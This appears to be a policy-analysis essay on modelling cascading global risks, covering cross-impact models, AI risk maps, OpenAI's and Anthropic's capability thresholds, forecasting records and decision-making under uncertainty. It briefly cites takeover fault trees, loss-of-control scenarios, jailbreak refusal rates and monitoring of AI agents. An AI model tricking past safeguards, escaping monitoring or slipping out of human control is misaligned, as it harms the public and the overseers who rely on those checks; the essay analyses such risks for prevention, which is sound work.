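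The Cascade Institute has applied cross-impact balances to the whole world. In *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*, Homer-Dixon (2026) divides the world into 11 systems, including energy, health, the economy and information technology, each with three to five possible states. That makes 4.05 million combinations, of which only 11 are self-consistent. The table shows the three that he describes in detail.

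| Scenario | Main features | Starting combinations that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Illiberal blocs | Illiberal democracies, rival blocs, low growth | 1,674,576 (41%) |
| Mad Max | Failed states, economic collapse, widespread violence | 688,451 (17%) |
| Hope | Strong democracies, low violence, clean energy | 51,733 (1.3%) |

Homer-Dixon calls the Hope scenario "neither speculative nor aspirational" because it follows mathematically from nearly 2,000 judgements about cause and effect. The mathematics is sound, but the scenario can be no more certain than those judgements. The exact count is 1,832, one for every cell of the matrix, so it includes the cells scored zero. A zero can mean that there is no effect, that opposite effects cancel out, or that the team was too unsure to say.

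The non-zero scores are also a problem, because a high score here means high confidence that an influence exists, whereas in Weimer-Jehle's version it means a strong influence. A weak influence that everyone is sure of can therefore score 3, while a possibly devastating but poorly understood one scores 1. The weak influence then counts for more when the model adds the scores.

The percentages in the table count starting combinations without weighting them by likelihood, so they are not probabilities either. They also depend on the rule for changing inconsistent factors. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the model that changed all inconsistent factors at once. In that version, about 10,000 combinations led to Hope, a fifth of the number in the 2026 version, which changes one factor at a time and forbids some jumps. The rule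 may not account for the whole difference, because the scores probably changed as well. The Mad Max scenario has a different energy supply in the two versions.

Homer-Dixon also reports that one route into the Hope scenario starts only four steps from the present state of the world, but moving all of humanity from a medium to a low burden of disease counts as a single step. The model is most useful for explaining why good outcomes, such as strong democracy and low violence, might support one another. It gives little indication of how hard those outcomes would be to reach, and the team is still studying which pathways are plausible.

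### Maps of AI risks

Most work on AI risk still considers risks one at a time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each of 24 types of risk, the experts estimated the probabilities of different levels of harm over five years, under two scenarios. These estimates are good for ranking risks, but they cannot show whether two risks would be worse together. Asking how each risk affects every other would have required 552 more judgements from each expert. Even without these questions, only 163 of the 826 people whose responses the researchers could track completed the survey.

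Chin likewise traces separate pathways for six catastrophic AI risks, including cyberattack and gradual loss of control. He classifies the biological and chemical risk as linear, so ordinary step-by-step methods should suit it, and recommends system-theoretic analysis for risks that involve feedback. Analysts still have to map the links between these pathways, such as how a cyberattack on a hospital could worsen an outbreak.

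Other researchers have used trees and networks. Koessler and Schuett list fault trees, event trees and influence diagrams of a takeover by superintelligent AI, all from 2017. They also list a cross-impact analysis by Kilian and co-authors, which examines how technical and social factors might shape AI's future. They think fault and event trees may be too simple on their own, because a catastrophe would involve political and economic interactions as well as failed components.

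*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers the most quantitative method. It divides a risk into steps and asks experts how much an AI model of a given capability would change each one. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The method relies on experts because the relation between a model's capability and real harm is too complex to calculate directly. Unlike an arrow on a diagram or a single score, the ranges at least show how unsure the experts are.

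*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* covers AI, climate, synthetic biology and financial markets together. It projects 19 indicators to 2075 under five scenarios, then combines shocks on the assumption that their effects multiply. The results show what would follow if the effects did multiply, but not whether they would, which is the main thing a decision-maker needs to know.

### Evidence on reliability

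Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of how accurate cross-impact analysis is. The method has existed since the 1960s, and one form of it, cross-impact balances, is in regular use. The *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page of ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre that developed this form, lists energy, climate and sustainability as typical fields. Long use shows that people find a method helpful for organising their thoughts, but not that its results are accurate.

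Engineering methods have been tested more, because reactors and aircraft produce failures to compare with the models. A 1975 American study of reactor accidents used event trees and fault trees, and concluded that small leaks of cooling water posed a greater danger than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. A 1978 review found that the study greatly understated its own uncertainty, but the accident at Three Mile Island the next year did begin with a small leak. The method had identified an important kind of accident without giving a trustworthy probability for it, even though engineers knew the reactor's parts well.

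The choice of experts matters at least as much as the mathematics. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, point out that small, hand-picked groups usually build scenarios. A dominant member can decide the outcome, and the group rarely records who disagreed. Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their team cannot reflect all worldviews, but they expect the errors in their scores to be mostly unbiased and so to cancel out. This is doubtful, because members of a small team who share a theory of polycrisis are likely to make some of the same errors.

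Ross and Ross propose replacing the expert panel with a language model that plays five experts who argue with each other, and they applied this method to Germany's energy transition. The method is cheap, easy to repeat and unusually well documented, with transcripts of more than 250,000 words. But five characters played by one model share its blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Comparing the model's scores with those of several independent human panels would be more useful.

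Omitted links are harder to detect than wrong ones, because readers can only question the judgements they can see. In the cyberattack example, omitting the effect that reliance has on patching doesn't change the result, but omitting the effect that spread has on patching removes both self-consistent combinations. Readers could not tell from the finished table that a link that changes the result was missing. An analysis can also omit a whole factor, such as defenders' own use of AI.

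Analysts can test how much a result depends on uncertain scores. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, runs a cross-impact balance many times with scores drawn at random from a plausible range, and separately adds sudden shocks or changes the assumptions about how the system works. Outcomes that appear in nearly every run don't depend much on any one expert's opinion, while rare ones may be surprises worth preparing for. Adding shocks also lets analysts learn something about triggers, which they can't do with the standard version.

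Random variation covers only the uncertainty built into the model. If every expert believes a link is positive when it is actually negative, most runs will repeat the mistake. Ross warns against treating the resulting trajectories as validated forecasts and describes the method as "structured expert judgement stepped through time". His warning also applies to the search for pathways to the Hope scenario.

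A better test would be to score the links between health, trade, food and energy using only what experts knew in 2019, then compare the result with what had happened by 2022. Scorers would find it hard to ignore what they now know, so it would be better still to publish scores now, with the reasons for each, and check them in five years. Homer-Dixon plans to publish the full matrix and its justifications so that others can enter their own scores. Two teams could also score the same matrix independently and compare results within weeks. If they disagreed about which combinations were self-consistent, the map would mainly reflect the judgment of the people who made it.

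## Warning signs and decisions under uncertainty

A warning sign is of little use unless somebody has already decided how to respond to it. An indicator becomes a tripwire when it has four parts: a measurable quantity, a threshold, a response agreed in advance, and enough time for the response to work. The experiment on two fertilised lakes had all four, including enough time for the algal bloom to fade.

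The easiest mistake in setting a warning level is misjudging how much time it leaves to respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI models become dangerous once they can complete tasks that take an expert 32 hours, and that developers need a year to notice this and build safeguards. The warning level then has to be about 11 hours if task length doubles every 8 months, but about 5.5 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated these two doubling times for cyber tasks three months apart. A developer that kept its warning level at 11 hours would have about seven months to respond, instead of twelve, if the doubling time were 4.7 months.

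### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

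In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cyber capability. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. The seven months between the two designations are only a rough guide to the pace of progress, because OpenAI did not measure how far the February model was above or below the High level.

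The framework partly worked as a tripwire. While the Critical level was still only a possibility, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. But the model's capability was hard to measure. Astra scored 100% on a public test of the ability to write attacks, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. The company built a new test from 20 recent flaws and had experts assess the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number, so the final decision was a judgement.

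The response was also only a partial halt. Some work on Astra continued under the stricter controls, and on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the framework that month. This may be consistent with the promise, since OpenAI was specifying safeguards during those weeks. But a company that writes a safety standard while a finished model is on hold has a strong reason to write one that the model can meet.

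Those safeguards did improve. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts, which makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

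Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, although many people had thought the commitment was unconditional.

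Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total risk depends on every developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 4.9%. If one developer pauses and nothing else changes, that chance falls to 3.9%. But if the pause lets a careless rival take the lead, and that rival's risk rises to 2.5%, the chance becomes 5.4%. Whether a lone pause helps therefore depends on how much it raises the risk from other developers, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

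The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Any threshold has this problem if the organization that judges whether it has been crossed would also have to pay for the safeguards or pause its own work.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a published report calling the risk unacceptable will not have the same effect if the company carries on. They came to see the change more positively because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports, and because they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would probably not keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

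The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay extremely capable models if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. That is the hardest case, and the one where outsiders would most like to know beforehand what Anthropic would do.

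In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a model without any such commitment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* puts the delay at six weeks or more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted it and described the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down, but competitors and governments can't rely on it to do so again.

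One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company has redefined it several times and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One test is now whether the rate of progress has doubled, or soon will, compared with the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. If AI tools sped up research while other factors slowed it by the same amount, the threshold would not count as crossed. This test is reasonable for detecting runaway progress, but it would miss a growing dependence on AI to do the research until the other factors stopped slowing it.

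### Thresholds for the whole industry

Both companies now want common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

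Unlike the definition of Critical, perplexity at least provides a number. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist considers the figures hard to compare between laboratories and accepts that they miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. For example, added words helped a model solve arithmetic problems in 2022 without changing its perplexity, because nobody had retrained it. Outsiders also cannot check the values OpenAI publishes, which come from its internal code.

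In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Amodei (2026) prefers legislation. According to Diario TI, he wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds and block models that pass them without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't suggest where to set the thresholds. He also proposes a 60- to 90-day wait before a much more capable model may help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who considers slower progress inadequate and wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would still require someone to define "too powerful", a problem OpenAI and Anthropic have not solved.

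### The record of forecasts

Tripwires matter more because forecasts of AI are unreliable. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about global risks and near-term progress, and in 2025 it checked the forecasts that had come due. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups had thought AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did so that July. In 2026 the institute said the median expert on a newer panel was probably still underestimating progress.

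Four benchmarks are a small sample, and one unexpected advance could have raised all the scores. Forecasters have also expected too much of AI. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still train and hire them. Experts also expected AI to help novices in the laboratory trial far more than it did. These errors suggest that AI passes tests sooner than people expect but takes longer than they expect to make a difference elsewhere.

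That pattern is compatible with *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform the economy over decades. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. The argument is about adoption, so rising benchmark scores do not refute it. But slow adoption gives little protection against cyberattack, because a criminal can start using a new model the day it is released, while the hospital he attacks may still be waiting for the budget to improve its defenses.

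In the 2022 study, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The forecasting record does not settle this disagreement, because the institute found no clear relationship between people's near-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision-making as a way to choose policies under these conditions. Analysts simulate how a proposed policy would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for what the failures have in common, change the policy to address it, and test it again. The aim is a policy that performs acceptably across many futures, even if it is not the best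 in any of them.

A water agency in southern California used the method to test its long-term plan. The plan failed mainly in futures where the region became drier, imported supplies fell and less rain soaked into the ground. The planners could see which weakness to repair without agreeing on how likely that combination was.

The Federation of American Scientists describes three views of AI, which serve here as possible futures in a small example. In the "mirage" view, people exaggerate what AI can do, and the dangers are fraud, wasted money and distracted governments. In the "normal technology" view, AI is powerful but manageable, and harm comes from fallible institutions and from giving more people dangerous abilities. In the "autonomous power" view, AI systems may become more capable than people, and people could then lose control of them. The table gives invented losses for three policies.

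| Policy | Mirage | Normal technology | Autonomous power | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for clearer evidence | 0 | 40 | 200 | 140 |
| Impose strict limits now | 50 | 45 | 60 | 50 |
| Build capacity and set tripwires | 10 | 20 | 90 | 30 |

Regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the smallest possible loss in the same future. Waiting has a regret of 140 under autonomous power, because its loss is 200 and the loss from strict limits is 60. The third policy has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the lowest expected loss for anyone who gives autonomous power a probability between about 9% and 45%, however they divide the remaining probability among the other futures. People who disagree substantially about AI could therefore support the same policy.

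The result depends on whether the tripwires work. If they failed often enough to raise the third policy's loss under autonomous power from 90 to 150, its regret in that future would be 90, and strict limits would become the better choice. The result also depends on which futures the analyst includes, since one extreme future can dominate the comparison. And if the loss were human extinction, many people would reject any table that gave it a number to compare with the cost of regulation.

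### Five questions and several layers of defence

The Federation of American Scientists recommends five questions for exposing the assumptions behind a proposal. Applying them to Amodei's waiting period shows where it is weakest.

1. Who or what is the relevant actor? Here it is mainly an AI system that helps to design its successor.
2. What evidence and historical comparisons does the proposal rely on? It relies on recent trends in AI research, since no earlier technology has designed its own successor.
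3. What kind of risk does it address? It addresses the loss of human control.
4. What evidence would support or challenge the existence of that risk? A sustained rise in the speed of AI progress, with no other explanation, would support it.
5. Will the evidence arrive in time to change course? Perhaps not, because Anthropic has struggled even to define the acceleration it is looking for.

The fifth question is the most useful because it separates cases where it is sensible to wait for evidence from cases where the evidence may be the disaster itself. If a proposal has a poor answer to this question, the federation suggests asking whether researchers could collect the evidence sooner.

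The federation recommends several layers of policy, with capable government agencies as the foundation. The other layers are better testing, controls on the models themselves, careful use in high-risk institutions, measures that help defenders more than attackers, and resilience to whatever harm still occurs. These layers could share a weakness if they all relied on what AI companies chose to disclose, so the federation wants agencies to be able to judge claims about AI without depending entirely on the companies' assurances.

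### Four places to intervene

A government that wants to make a crisis less likely or less harmful can act on the stress, the coupling between systems, the trigger, or recovery.

| Intervention | Example | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the stress | Replace hospitals' outdated computers | Years of spending with little visible benefit | The crisis comes before the work is finished |
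| Loosen the coupling | Keep food stocks and separate computer networks | Lower efficiency, and less help from others after a small shock | A forgotten link remains |
| Prevent the trigger | Screen DNA orders and monitor AI agents | Delays to legitimate work | A different trigger has the same effect |
| Prepare recovery | Keep offline backups and spare staff | Resources that sit idle in normal years | The same event destroys the reserves |

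Constantin reports that OpenAI's preventive monitoring of its agents adds about 20% to the computing power required. OpenAI also warns that its checks on Astra may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cyber security, so safeguards against attackers can also hinder people who fix security flaws.

Adding a safeguard also makes a system more complex, and the safeguard itself can fail. In 1966 a metal plate added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

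Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 hospitals each have an independent 1% chance a year of losing their computers to an attack. They all install a security product that stops 80% of these attacks but has a 0.5% chance a year of disabling every customer at once. The average number of hospitals affected falls from 1 to 0.7 a year, so the purchase is sensible for each hospital. But the region can now expect all 100 to fail together about once in 200 years, which would practically never have happened before. Dividing the hospitals between two different products would avoid most of that danger, though it would cost more to run.

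Preventing triggers makes most sense when a crisis can start in only a few ways and someone can monitor a step they share, such as ordering synthetic DNA. When triggers are numerous or unknown, reducing stress and preparing for recovery are safer choices, because measures such as keeping spare nurses help after an epidemic, a flood or a cyberattack. Recovery plans don't help against a permanent loss, so it has to be prevented even when prevention is expensive and uncertain.

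### What governments assess

In October 2024, RAND published an assessment of global catastrophic risk required by a 2022 US law. It covered asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. It treated AI partly as something that could worsen the other dangers, which is closer to the idea of converging risk than treating each hazard separately.

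Britain separates acute risks, which are distinct events such as a flood or an attack, from chronic risks, which wear down society slowly. Its 2025 National Risk Register describes 89 acute risks, and the Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025 adds 26 chronic ones. Acute risks are roughly triggers, and chronic risks are roughly stresses. Publishing the lists separately makes each easier to use, but an official planning for a cyberattack still has to work out which chronic risks would make it worse.

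Several conditions have changed since these documents were written. When RAND published its assessment, New START was still in force and no developer had reported a model at the Critical level. The American law requires a new assessment only every ten years, which is often enough for asteroids but not nearly often enough for AI.

Williams and Freund note that 11 other companies have followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for newer AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. These reports are more frequent than a national assessment and could give officials earlier warning, though developers still write them about their own models.

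Neither the American assessment nor the British lists are tripwires, because they don't commit a government to a specific action when a risk reaches a specific level. Ministers could turn some entries into tripwires by adding a threshold and a response. For example, they could commit to releasing emergency funds for hospital IT staff whenever the backlog of critical security updates passes a set size.
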